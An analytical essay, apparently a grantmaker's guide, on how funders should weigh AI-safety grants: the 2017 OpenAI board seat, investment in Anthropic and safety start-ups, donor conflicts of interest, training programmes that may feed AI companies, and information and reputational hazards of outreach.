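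A critic also asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had other ways to raise the money. Moskovitz answered that young organizations commonly offer seats to large backers, and that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's leaders, had been relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined. If so, Open Philanthropy might have got the same seat for a much smaller grant. A funder buying influence should pay as little as it can, because any extra money supports the company's research without adding to the funder's influence.

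### What the board seat achieved

Moskovitz said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns on the board and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. He added that a director's effect is hard to prove and that there might be legal limits on what anyone could share. According to one secondhand account, the seat led to good changes that confidentiality agreements prevent people from describing. That may be true, but other funders who use the grant as a precedent shouldn't give much weight to a benefit that nobody can describe.

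In 2019, two years into the grant, OpenAI created a for-profit arm and began taking money from investors. In 2021 Karnofsky left the board because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped to found Anthropic, a competitor. Open Philanthropy thus lost its seat because of a relationship it had disclosed as a conflict in 2017. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, so the board still included someone with similar concerns.

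They used it in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. After staff protested, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him, including Toner, left. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, later said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board.

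People still disagree about whether this shows that the grant failed. Defenders can say that the seat gave a real chance of changing the company, since the directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive and for a few days it looked as though he might stay out. But the board's formal votes gave it less control than they seemed to, because employees could threaten to leave and take their skills to an investor who wanted them. A funder judging a board seat has to consider who could undo the board's decisions.

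Donors can't rely on the courts either. Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and the jury found against him (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The attorneys general of California and Delaware did obtain some oversight when OpenAI reorganised. They can meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year, and they are entitled to 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight (80,000 Hours, *OpenAI*). The nonprofit kept a 26 percent stake and authority over safety decisions. These powers may prove weak in practice, but unlike a director's goodwill, they don't depend on one person staying in the job.

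In January 2023, before Altman's dismissal, Karnofsky discussed the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad if everything else stays the same. But he rejected the idea that OpenAI had been bad for the world, and thought it cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also distinguished the company's effect from the grant's, since much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. (The transcript garbles the sentence in which he ranks it among Open Philanthropy's grants, so people shouldn't cite it for or against him.)

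Open Philanthropy had planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three, but it doesn't appear to have published any of them. The grant page still had no follow-up in 2025. The grant was not renewed, but by 2020 OpenAI had investors and no longer needed a charity's money, so the lack of renewal doesn't necessarily reflect a verdict on the company, as some people have assumed. Without published reviews, others have judged the grant by current news. In mid-2023, a defender said it had been worthwhile because OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its existing computing power to alignment, but OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of that work the following May.

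A funder might have good reasons to keep a review of a board's work private. It could still publish its conclusion, or say that it did the review and can't discuss it. If it does neither, outsiders, including the next funder, can't tell whether the influence justified the money.

### Anthropic and the case for a careful leader

Some of the people who now fund AI safety grants also helped start one of the largest AI companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Jaan Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt also invested. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy staff member, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

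An investor who backs a company like this relies on founders who already share the investor's concerns, whereas Open Philanthropy in 2017 hoped to change the minds of founders who didn't. The theory is that a careful company makes the whole industry safer if it is one of the leaders. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top".

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, explains how it might work in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Anthropic can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, try out policies that governments could later require, and publish findings on what powerful models can do. If it is also a more attractive employer, competitors may have to become more responsible to keep their staff. He doubts that withdrawing would help, because he thinks many of the other companies don't want to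 slow down at all and would welcome Anthropic's departure for improving their chances of winning. He would expect only a slight slowdown even if everyone who shared his concerns stopped working on capabilities.

This is the same counterfactual argument as for OpenAI, and it gets weaker as the company's models improve, because a leader speeds up the field more than a company that is catching up. Amodei has said that Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but delayed general release until June while it strengthened its safeguards against cyberattacks. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks the delay used up much of "a several-month model lead". The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for safety, but the lead is equally good evidence that it was doing something its competitors couldn't yet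 do.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) isn't sure whether expecting to be safer than others morally justifies building a technology that threatens everyone. But he argues that anyone who makes that choice must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to force it. On this view, a careful company should spend much of its influence on getting everyone to stop.

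### The November 2026 statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

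Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, points out that the signatories disagree about much else. Soares and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories run or helped to found other AI companies and would gain if Anthropic lost its reputation. The number of signatories is therefore poor evidence of how dangerous the company is. The specific charges are more useful, and most of them overlap with nine that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, had put to Amodei in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out both sides.

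| Charge | Reply | What a funder can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't show that risks were under control | It needed the flexibility | Investors can't rely on a promise that the company can rewrite |
| It spends heavily on speeding up AI research and has agreed deals for $500 billion of computing power | This is ordinary business, and began before Amodei called for slower progress | The investors' money did go into capabilities |
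| It gave Congress a draft bill that would override parts of state safety law | It could have handled this better; it had also backed a stronger version of California's safety law than the one that passed | The company's lobbying needs checking bill by bill |

In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs says the draft bill put ideas the company had already published into legal language and left out some that the company would like to see in law.

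Amodei answered Calvin with his own list. Besides delaying Mythos, he said, Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons, refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, and accepted safeguards so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against it. He also admitted mistakes. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, though he thinks Anthropic had to make some of them for other reasons. He concludes that even the best available company may not be good enough.

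Anthropic's supporters and critics often answer different questions. The introduction to the statement says that Anthropic's competitors are racing too, and singles Anthropic out for presenting itself as a safety company. Even if every charge is true, the world might still be better off with Anthropic than without it. Some critics do claim that the world is worse off. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Anthropic aims to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially.

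An early investor would have needed to make the stronger comparison, but nobody can reliably guess what seven talented researchers would have done instead. Investors could have been more certain about how the company would change. Anthropic now has over 5,000 employees, and former staff told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that it raised more than $81 billion when it went public, which is more than 650 times the first $124 million.

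Early funding has the most effect, both good and bad. A philanthropist who bought Anthropic shares today would neither speed up the company nor gain any say in it, but the first funder of the next such company may do both. Screening should therefore be strictest when a company is small and its people look most trustworthy.

A company's legal structure can preserve some of its founders' aims. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh a public mission against profit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares, appoints some of those directors. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays a critic's complaint that the trust and the board are weak and open to investors' influence, and that at least one director appointed by the trust has no visible interest in catastrophic risk. Before investing, a funder can check who appoints the trustees, what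 they can veto and whether shareholders can change the rules.

### Start-ups that sell safety

Most for-profit applicants are much smaller. They might sell software that monitors AI agents, tools that find faults in models, or protection against attacks. Running such work as a business has good reasons behind it, since paying customers show that a tool is useful and a successful company can grow far beyond what grants would pay for.

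Investors usually want more growth than the market for safety can offer. Suppose a monitoring company discovers that its records of agents' mistakes would help developers train better agents. It could sell the records once for more than its monitoring service earns in a year. A nonprofit would face the same temptation, but its directors wouldn't have a duty to shareholders hoping for a large return.

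The interpretability company Goodfire shows how these pressures can build up. In April 2025 it raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, in a round led by Menlo Ventures, which also backs Anthropic. Goodfire has since moved from inspecting finished models to shaping what models learn in training. Its founders may well have made this change for scientific reasons, but it also makes the technology far more valuable to companies that want stronger models, as one would expect if investors' interests had an influence.

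A second problem with the investment is that Goodfire is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, so a company partly owned by Anthropic now examines Anthropic's main competitor. OpenAI evidently considers this acceptable, but a funder asked to support Goodfire's assessments should know about the stake before reading them.

A funder can often support the public part of a start-up's work without buying shares. It might pay for a free version of the monitoring tool, or for an independent test of how well it works. If the company needs investment, the funder should look at who else is investing and how many votes they have. It should also ask what the company will sell if its safety product fails, because the funder's money may end up supporting that business.

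Nonprofit status doesn't remove the problem entirely, since staff can leave a grantee and set up a company, as the founders of Mechanize did.

### Donors with shares in AI companies

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in this part of the field because the same people are donors, investors and advisers. The clearest case is Karnofsky, whose marriage gives him a large financial stake in Anthropic. 80,000 Hours notes that this would prevent people from seeing him as independent wherever he worked. Other funders shouldn't count his opinion of the company as independent evidence, although the conflict doesn't make his arguments wrong and he held several of the same views before Anthropic existed.

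At a valuation of $1 trillion, one-thousandth of Anthropic is worth $1 billion, as much as Coefficient Giving expects to grant for AI safety in 2026. A law that reduced the company's value by a tenth would cost a donor with that stake $100 million. The donor might sincerely support such a law, but the staff who choose the donor's grants will know about the shares and may hesitate to fund a project that campaigns for it.

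Money from AI companies may soon affect far more of the field. Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. Pillai's *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* values those shares at $48 billion. If the fund spent 2 percent of that a year on AI safety, it would roughly match Coefficient Giving's expected spending. Grantees would then depend on the share price of a company that many of them ought to be criticising. But refusing the money would leave much useful work undone, and Anthropic might use the money for something worse.

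Disclosure helps outsiders judge a decision, but readers who learned about the ties in the OpenAI grant still couldn't tell how those ties had affected it. A funder can do better by keeping people who own shares in a company, or have close relatives there, out of decisions about that company and its direct competitors, and by recording who took part. It can also have someone with no stake write the case against the grant. Giving away shares, as Coefficient Giving does, removes the financial interest but not the friendships. The rule on competitors matters most where a whole team has invested in the same company, because a grant to that company's rival or critic raises the same conflict.

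### What to settle before paying

A funder that wants influence should first write down which decisions it hopes to change. Someone could later check whether the funder used a right to see test results before each release, or a veto over weakening the company's safety rules, but "a voice on safety" is too vague to check. The funder should then ask whether it could get the same right more cheaply, for example by funding one safety team instead of the whole company.

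The funder should next examine how the company could take back the influence. It might create a subsidiary over which the board has less control, appoint more directors, or find richer investors who don't care whether the funder stays. A right in a contract or in the company's founding documents is harder to remove than an informal role. The funder should also decide who would replace its representative, who may have to leave because of illness, a new job or a marriage.

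Finally, it should name the events that would show the plan had failed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy could have written that it would reconsider if OpenAI took money from profit-seeking investors. That would have prompted a review in 2019, before the three-year term ended. The questions it actually set were about shared views and concrete differences, which are harder to answer and easier to interpret favorably. At least one warning sign should be a fact that outsiders can see despite confidentiality.

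These checks would probably have improved the OpenAI grant without ruling it out. A $3 million grant for a safety team, with a board seat, a named successor and a published review, would have kept much of the possible influence and supported far less general research. OpenAI might have refused these terms, but Open Philanthropy would then have learned how much the company valued its advice without the other $27 million.

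## Judging training programmes that may supply AI companies with staff

A funder may supply AI companies with staff even if it never gives them money. Fellowships, courses, university groups and career advice bring able people into AI safety and teach them how modern models work. Some of these people then join AI companies, and a few end up making models more capable. Grantmakers call this funding capacity-building or field-building. It is harder to screen than research because people can change jobs long after the grant ends.

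### The case for building capacity

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal, a member of the team, defends its work in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Her main argument is that someone who spends a little time getting an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life almost doubles their own lifetime impact. She thinks many of the people now being considered for jobs at METR, Apollo or Anthropic's safety teams would do more good by starting capacity-building organizations instead.

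This works only if programmes change careers. In 2023 Bergal's team asked 329 people to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty percent named something the team was funding. University groups came up most often (25 percent), followed by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice (20 percent). Bergal warns that the team found some respondents through capacity-building organizations, that respondents knew who was asking, and that the answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022.

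The choice of respondents is a bigger problem for someone screening for harm. The team surveyed people who were doing work it considered valuable, or who seemed likely to do such work. It probably wouldn't have surveyed a student whom a university group had led into ordinary capabilities work. The survey is decent evidence that programmes change careers, but it can't show how often they change them for the worse.

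Bergal also collected nine people's accounts of how they got into the field. Two of them now work at AI companies. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance before he had a call with 80,000 Hours and spent a year on internships, and he is now at Google DeepMind. Gabriel Wu ran Harvard's AI safety group and then joined OpenAI to work on alignment. Bergal counts both as successes, but a funder who thinks safety staff mainly help companies sell their models might disagree.

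### Do the AI companies count as results?

One commenter under Bergal's post argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of earlier efforts to get people working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). The commenter wasn't sure the three companies should count when judging this kind of capacity-building, but wrote that if they do, it has probably done much more harm than good so far.

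Habryka, of LessWrong, found this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly has to count the benefits the same way. The same efforts, he said, built a community with a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, which people now turn to for advice on what to do. He thought that might outweigh the harm from acceleration. Bergal agreed, and doubted that AI progress would have been much slower without the movement. She also expects new programmes to speed up AI far less than the early ones did, because so many other people and so much other money have since entered the field.

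Habryka is right that costs and benefits need the same treatment, but a total doesn't help much in judging a particular proposal. Bergal's point about the future is more useful. An industry this size would barely change with one more engineer, but it might with one more founder, and the companies on the commenter's list are there because of a few founders. MATS, a research fellowship, says that around 10 percent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups. A reviewer should look closely at what those start-ups sell.

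Habryka also thinks the total combines two kinds of capacity-building, one predictably very good and the other predictably very bad. His short test is which incentives people will face after the programme. A programme is suspect if it mostly sends people to places that will reward them for building more powerful AI or for becoming powerful themselves, and promising if it puts them in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. He called this only the best short version he had, and said that individual organizations can differ from the rest of their kind.

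By this test, a course for journalists would pass, and a coding bootcamp whose graduates mostly join AI companies would fail, even if everyone on it cared about safety. Company safety teams are harder to judge, because their members are supposed to find faults in the models but their pay and shares depend on the company doing well. The test happens to favour Habryka's own kind of work, since much of what LessWrong does is help people make sense of AI. It is still useful for assessing applicants, and a reviewer can partly apply it by checking which graduates the programme publicises and who employs its mentors.

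### Where graduates go

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, has published the most about its alumni. Fellows do research for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London under a mentor, who may work at a nonprofit, a university or an AI company. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people have taken part since late 2021. The best available counts, for MATS and similar fellowships, are these:

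| Who counted | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | Survey of alumni from its first four programmes, 72 replies | 78% in alignment, 1.4% in capabilities |
| MATS, 2026 | Not stated | 75% in alignment, transparency and security |
| A commenter under Bergal's post, apparently from MATS | "Longitudinal" career data, not shown | Eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities |
| Christopher Clay | 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships | About 4.5% at leading AI companies outside their safety teams |

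The 1.4 percent figure represents one person. MATS first published 7 percent, based on five people, then corrected it because two of them hadn't finished a programme in the period covered and two others had answered too late. Including the two late answers would make it three out of 74, or 4.1 percent, though MATS points out that other alumni also answered late. More than half of the alumni, roughly 85 people, didn't answer in time. If ten of them had gone into capabilities work, the true share would be about 7 percent.

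The categories also overlap. In the 2024 survey, people on company safety teams generally counted as working on alignment. One of the three alumni who chose capabilities described the job to MATS as "Alignment and pretraining". Pretraining is the main stage in which a model gains its abilities. When a reader asked what share of alumni worked at AI companies in any role, MATS said it was looking into that separately.

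If 75 percent of alumni work in safety, the eight-to-one ratio suggests that about 9 percent work in capabilities, which is higher than the 1.4 percent figure. This is only a rough check, because it combines two counts that may cover different people and dates.

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* has the advantage that Clay doesn't run any of the programmes. He gave the 4.5 percent, around 30 people, in reply to a commenter who asked how many fellows had gone to leading AI companies and in which roles. But he could only find people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who has moved into capabilities may have less reason to mention it. He sorted the jobs quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, and says the results are directional.

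A later MATS survey, from 2025, got 123 replies, which MATS warns are heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. Its analysis lists between 50 and 100 percent of each cohort at a "frontier lab" and, for most cohorts, an even higher share at AI safety organizations. The frontier lab figures probably count something other than current employers, so a reviewer shouldn't rely on them.

So probably between 1 and 10 percent of these fellows work on capabilities. A sceptical funder most needs to know what share work at AI companies, including on their safety teams, but nobody has published a reliable figure. That share may well be growing, since Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said in January 2026 that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. In a job advert, *Impact Analyst*, MATS admits that its understanding of its own impact is "still more qualitative than it should be".

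None of these counts include the people a programme attracts and then rejects. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places at MATS in summer 2026, and some of those it turned down will now be looking for other work in AI. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that wide outreach won't lower the field's quality, because selective programmes such as MATS can keep standards high. That may be true, but the argument doesn't cover what rejected applicants do next.

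### Should career advisers list jobs at AI companies?

Career advisers can send people to AI companies much more directly, by advertising the jobs. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic complained that, as far as they knew, 80,000 Hours was promoting ordinary jobs at OpenAI on its job board. The critic considered capabilities work about the worst thing a person could legally do, and thought a movement whose members say they believe this shouldn't treat such jobs as normal. Some people take these jobs planning to build skills and move to safety work later. The critic doubted that most of them ever do, and wanted to see numbers on how many had.

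Others in the discussion defended working at the companies. They said that capabilities jobs teach valuable skills, and that someone who spends half a career on capabilities and half on safety probably does more good than someone who stays out of AI. They also argued that if cautious people stay away, companies will hire less cautious ones. Safety-minded employees had already built safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and might one day help the companies coordinate. Some also thought that shunning company staff would backfire, because AI researchers far outnumber safety researchers and might turn against them.

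The argument that someone else would take the job gives only limited support for training people to fill it. If a company can easily fill a junior engineering post, a cautious applicant who takes it barely speeds up the company's work, but also does little to make it more careful. The argument is much stronger for posts with real influence over safety or security.

The argument about skills has weakened. One defender accepted it only until people could learn alignment about as well by doing alignment research. MATS now pays fellows $1,250 a week and gives them $2,000 a week of computing power to learn this way.

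A third argument is that safety researchers need a company's newest models. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd says this isn't true of most interpretability research, because the models anyone can download are now good enough. He thinks it is partly true of research on how weaker systems can supervise stronger ones.

A funder supporting a job board can therefore ask it to judge each job rather than each company. The board could list safety and security jobs, leave out those that mainly exist to produce stronger models, and print the case against the employer beside each listing. It could also ask people who take a capabilities job to gain skills to commit in advance to a leaving date. The critic, who ran an investment group whose members pledge to give away everything they make beyond $2 million, suggested a commitment of this kind. These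 steps would not satisfy someone who thinks company safety teams themselves do harm.

### An example with 100 trainees

Suppose a programme trains 100 people, and the funder somehow knows what each would have done without it.

| Where they go | Trainees | What they would have done otherwise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work outside AI companies | 45 | 35 the same, 10 work outside AI | 10 more in independent safety work |
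| Safety work at an AI company | 30 | 10 independent safety work, 20 work outside AI | 30 more in company safety work, 10 fewer in independent safety work |
| Capabilities work at an AI company | 10 | 4 the same, 6 work outside AI | 6 more in capabilities |
| Work outside AI | 15 | The same | None |

The programme could truthfully advertise that 75 percent of its alumni work in safety, even though it hasn't added anyone to independent safety work overall. The ten people it brought into that work only offset the ten who went to companies instead. It has added 30 people to company safety teams and six to capabilities.

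Count an independent safety researcher as +1, a capabilities researcher as −1 and someone outside AI as 0. If a safety researcher at a company is worth *v*, then

value of the programme = 30*v* − 6

The programme breaks even when *v* is 0.2. The total is +9 if company safety work is worth half as much as independent work, −6 if it is worth nothing, and −21 if it does half as much harm as capabilities work.

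Scoring capabilities researchers at −1 may be too harsh. In 2023, MATS estimated that one typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers, partly because most capabilities researchers worked on things that hardly mattered, such as image generation. On that estimate, the six do 0.6 to 1.2 units of harm, and the break-even value of *v* is between 0.02 and 0.04. The commenter with the eight-to-one ratio now puts the exchange rate nearer to one hundred. These are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, but if they are roughly right, the programme does more good than harm whenever company safety work does any real good.

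It could still be bad if *v* is negative. According to another commenter under Bergal's post, that might happen if safety staff make today's models reliable enough to sell, which speeds up development of the next ones, without learning how to control systems much smarter than people.

The result also depends on what fellows would have done without the programme. MATS argued in 2023 that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical fellow was a graduate student in a technical subject. If ten of the 20 who moved from outside AI into company safety work would otherwise have gone into capabilities, the value becomes 30*v* + 4, which is positive if *v* is above about −0.13. But MATS also said that it selects people who already want to reduce the risks from AI, who are therefore less likely to have gone into capabilities. A programme can't take full credit both for selecting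 someone who already cares about safety and for keeping that person out of capabilities work.

Some of the benefit may come from people who would have entered the field anyway. Kidd says that MATS aims more to speed up researchers than to convert them. The organisers of one introductory course from 2022 found that 85 of the 105 alumni who had since moved into AI safety had wanted to do so before they applied. If training makes the 35 people in the first row 10 percent more productive, that adds the equivalent of 3.5 people, and the break-even value of *v* falls from 0.2 to about 0.08.

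A funder can't measure *v* but can learn more about the alternative careers. MATS mentors rank their applicants, make offers to the top ones and put others on a waiting list. A funder could follow both groups for three years and record each person's employer and role, which would show roughly what similar people do without the fellowship. The comparison would make MATS look somewhat better than it is, because the people who got offers were ranked higher. Choosing at random among applicants of similar rank would remove this bias. Kidd has discussed such trials, though he notes that any harm from passing over better candidates would fall on the wider world.

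## Judging outreach and policy work: attention hazards and damage to reputation

While a training programme mainly affects its participants, outreach and policy projects try to influence voters, reporters, legislators and others who never applied to take part. No funder can track what all of them do with the message. Even an accurate report can give a dangerous reader an idea for causing harm. A clumsy campaign can turn officials against other groups in the field. Skilful campaigning can also do harm if it wins a law that leaves the world less safe.

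### Information hazards and attention hazards

The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be detailed, like the blueprint of a nuclear weapon, or just an idea. Bostrom points out that the idea of using fission to make a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.

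An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent fact or idea, even one that is already public. An attacker has to search among many ways to do harm, and anyone who points out the most effective ones shortens that search.

Suppose researchers have published 1,000 flaws in the software that runs power stations, and one of them would let an attacker cause a long blackout. An attacker who needs a day to check each flaw, and checks them in random order, will find it after about 500 days on average. Then a safety group publishes a report on the five flaws that worry it most, including the dangerous one. An attacker who checks those five first will find it after three days on average, even though the report contains no new facts. Bostrom warns that the better defenders are at identifying their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an enemy.

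An applicant who says that everything in a report is already public has answered only part of the objection. The reviewer should also ask what the project adds by selecting, ranking or publicising those facts, and whether the people who could fix the problem would learn as much from a private version.

Refusing the project may not remove the danger. Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary infers that it must be valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A funder who turns down a report because it might draw attention to a dangerous idea should do so quietly. Bostrom doesn't weigh these hazards against the benefits of information, so we can't conclude from his paper that safety groups should publish less.

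General warnings about AI can motivate people to build it. Someone who hears that AI could become powerful enough to destroy humanity may conclude that whoever builds it first will gain enormous power. Some people think this is how today's AI companies began.

### Did early warnings help to create the AI companies?

In February 2023, Sam Altman tweeted that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any mental task a person can). Altman added that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai". According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky was one of the first people to take superintelligent AI seriously. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, treats the tweet as a retort to Yudkowsky's public criticism. A retort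 is poor evidence of who accelerated AI most, but Altman's specific claims can be partly checked.

The link to DeepMind's first funding is well documented. Its founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the same 2010 conference as Yudkowsky, according to *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010). *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major backer with £1.4 million. About two years later, a warning about AI led fairly directly to more money for building it. Elon Musk told Hassabis that he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk hadn't considered this, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

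But DeepMind's founders already wanted to build AGI. Legg told TIME that his forecast of human-level AI by 2028 came from reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, who is known more for enthusiasm about AI than for warnings. Legg took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, as quoted in *Book review*, describes Hassabis as "never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis had also spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, so he might have found another way to reach him. The introduction probably helped DeepMind raise money when few investors cared about AI, but nobody has shown that the company would have failed without it.

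Warnings had a clearer influence on OpenAI. Before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The text, reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, recommends Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and thanks Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser for reading drafts. On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI, so it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A year later, Musk wrote in an email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* that they had created OpenAI because AI required caution and no one company or person should control it.

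According to Fortune (2026), Musk testified in April 2026 that OpenAI came from a single insult, when Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for putting humans before machines. Metz and colleagues date that quarrel to a party in July 2015. But Altman had already sent Musk a plan for the new organization on June 24, and Musk had answered "Agree on all" the same day. If those dates are right, the quarrel may have made Musk more determined, but it didn't start the project.

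The documents show that the warnings reached the founders and that people who took the warnings seriously supplied introductions and money, but not that powerful AI arrived any sooner as a result. In 2012 companies bid up to $44 million for Geoffrey Hinton and two students who had built an unusually accurate image classifier, and Google later paid $650 million for DeepMind. Companies this interested in AI would probably have built large laboratories even without hearing warnings about extinction. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, though his reviewer isn't convinced.

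The warnings also made the companies somewhat more careful. DeepMind's founders chose Google over a larger personal payout from Facebook, partly because Google agreed to keep their technology out of military use and to set up an independent board to oversee AGI. But Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended the board's first meeting, and Mallaby writes that they used what they heard there to help start a competitor.

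The warnings probably contributed to the founding of OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, DeepMind. Their effect on the pace of AI is unknown. Reviewers today should worry most about applicants telling investors, founders or generals that AI will bring enormous power and that a careless rival is about to get it. General warnings to the public now carry much less of this risk, because so many people have heard them. In a Politico poll cited in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

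### How one project can discredit others

Reputational harm happens when a group makes a careless mistake, demands something extreme or deceives people, and someone with influence concludes that similar groups are probably no better. An official might then cancel a meeting with another group, a journalist might stop quoting its staff, or a young researcher might choose a more respectable topic.

Suppose a group asks for $80,000 to brief legislators. The reviewer estimates a 10 percent chance that the group tells them something badly wrong, a 50 percent chance that they find out if it does, and a 40 percent chance that they then hold it against everyone else who works on AI safety. Together, these give a 2 percent chance of wider damage. If eight other groups would each lose access worth $500,000, the expected harm is 2 percent of $4 million, or $80,000, which is as much as the grant. If an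 outside expert checked the briefings and reduced the chance of a bad error to 2 percent, the expected harm would fall to $16,000. These numbers are invented, but making such an estimate requires a reviewer to say who would notice an error and what they would do about it.

The damage also depends on the kind of misconduct. A group can correct a careless mistake, and doing so quickly may even earn it some trust. An extreme demand may embarrass moderate groups or make them look reasonable by comparison. Deception does the most damage, because it gives people a reason to doubt other groups' claims that they can't easily check.

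A funder's other grants can cause trouble for a grantee, as happened to the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, federal departments and think tanks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. Its first funder was Open Philanthropy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Fortune (2023) summarised the charge as "covertly wielding influence". Critics feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately.

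*Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA* observes that readers could take the article to mean that the fellows might sympathise with the big AI companies. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI made this accusation more plausible, although that grant had nothing to do with the training programme for public servants.

Hostile coverage continued, but Horizon evidently kept its access. A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, plus others in the White House and two departments. It also says many fellows get full-time job offers from the offices where they worked. Some of these placements may have come before the Politico story, so the count can't show whether the criticism prevented others. The arrangement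 is legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay for such posts.

The second case is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg and the Guardian. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, its donors include Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI. In 2025 OpenAI complained privately to NBC about an October article. Roush (2025), in *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*, reports OpenAI's complaint that Tarbell had paid the article's writer and was partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups mentioned in the story.

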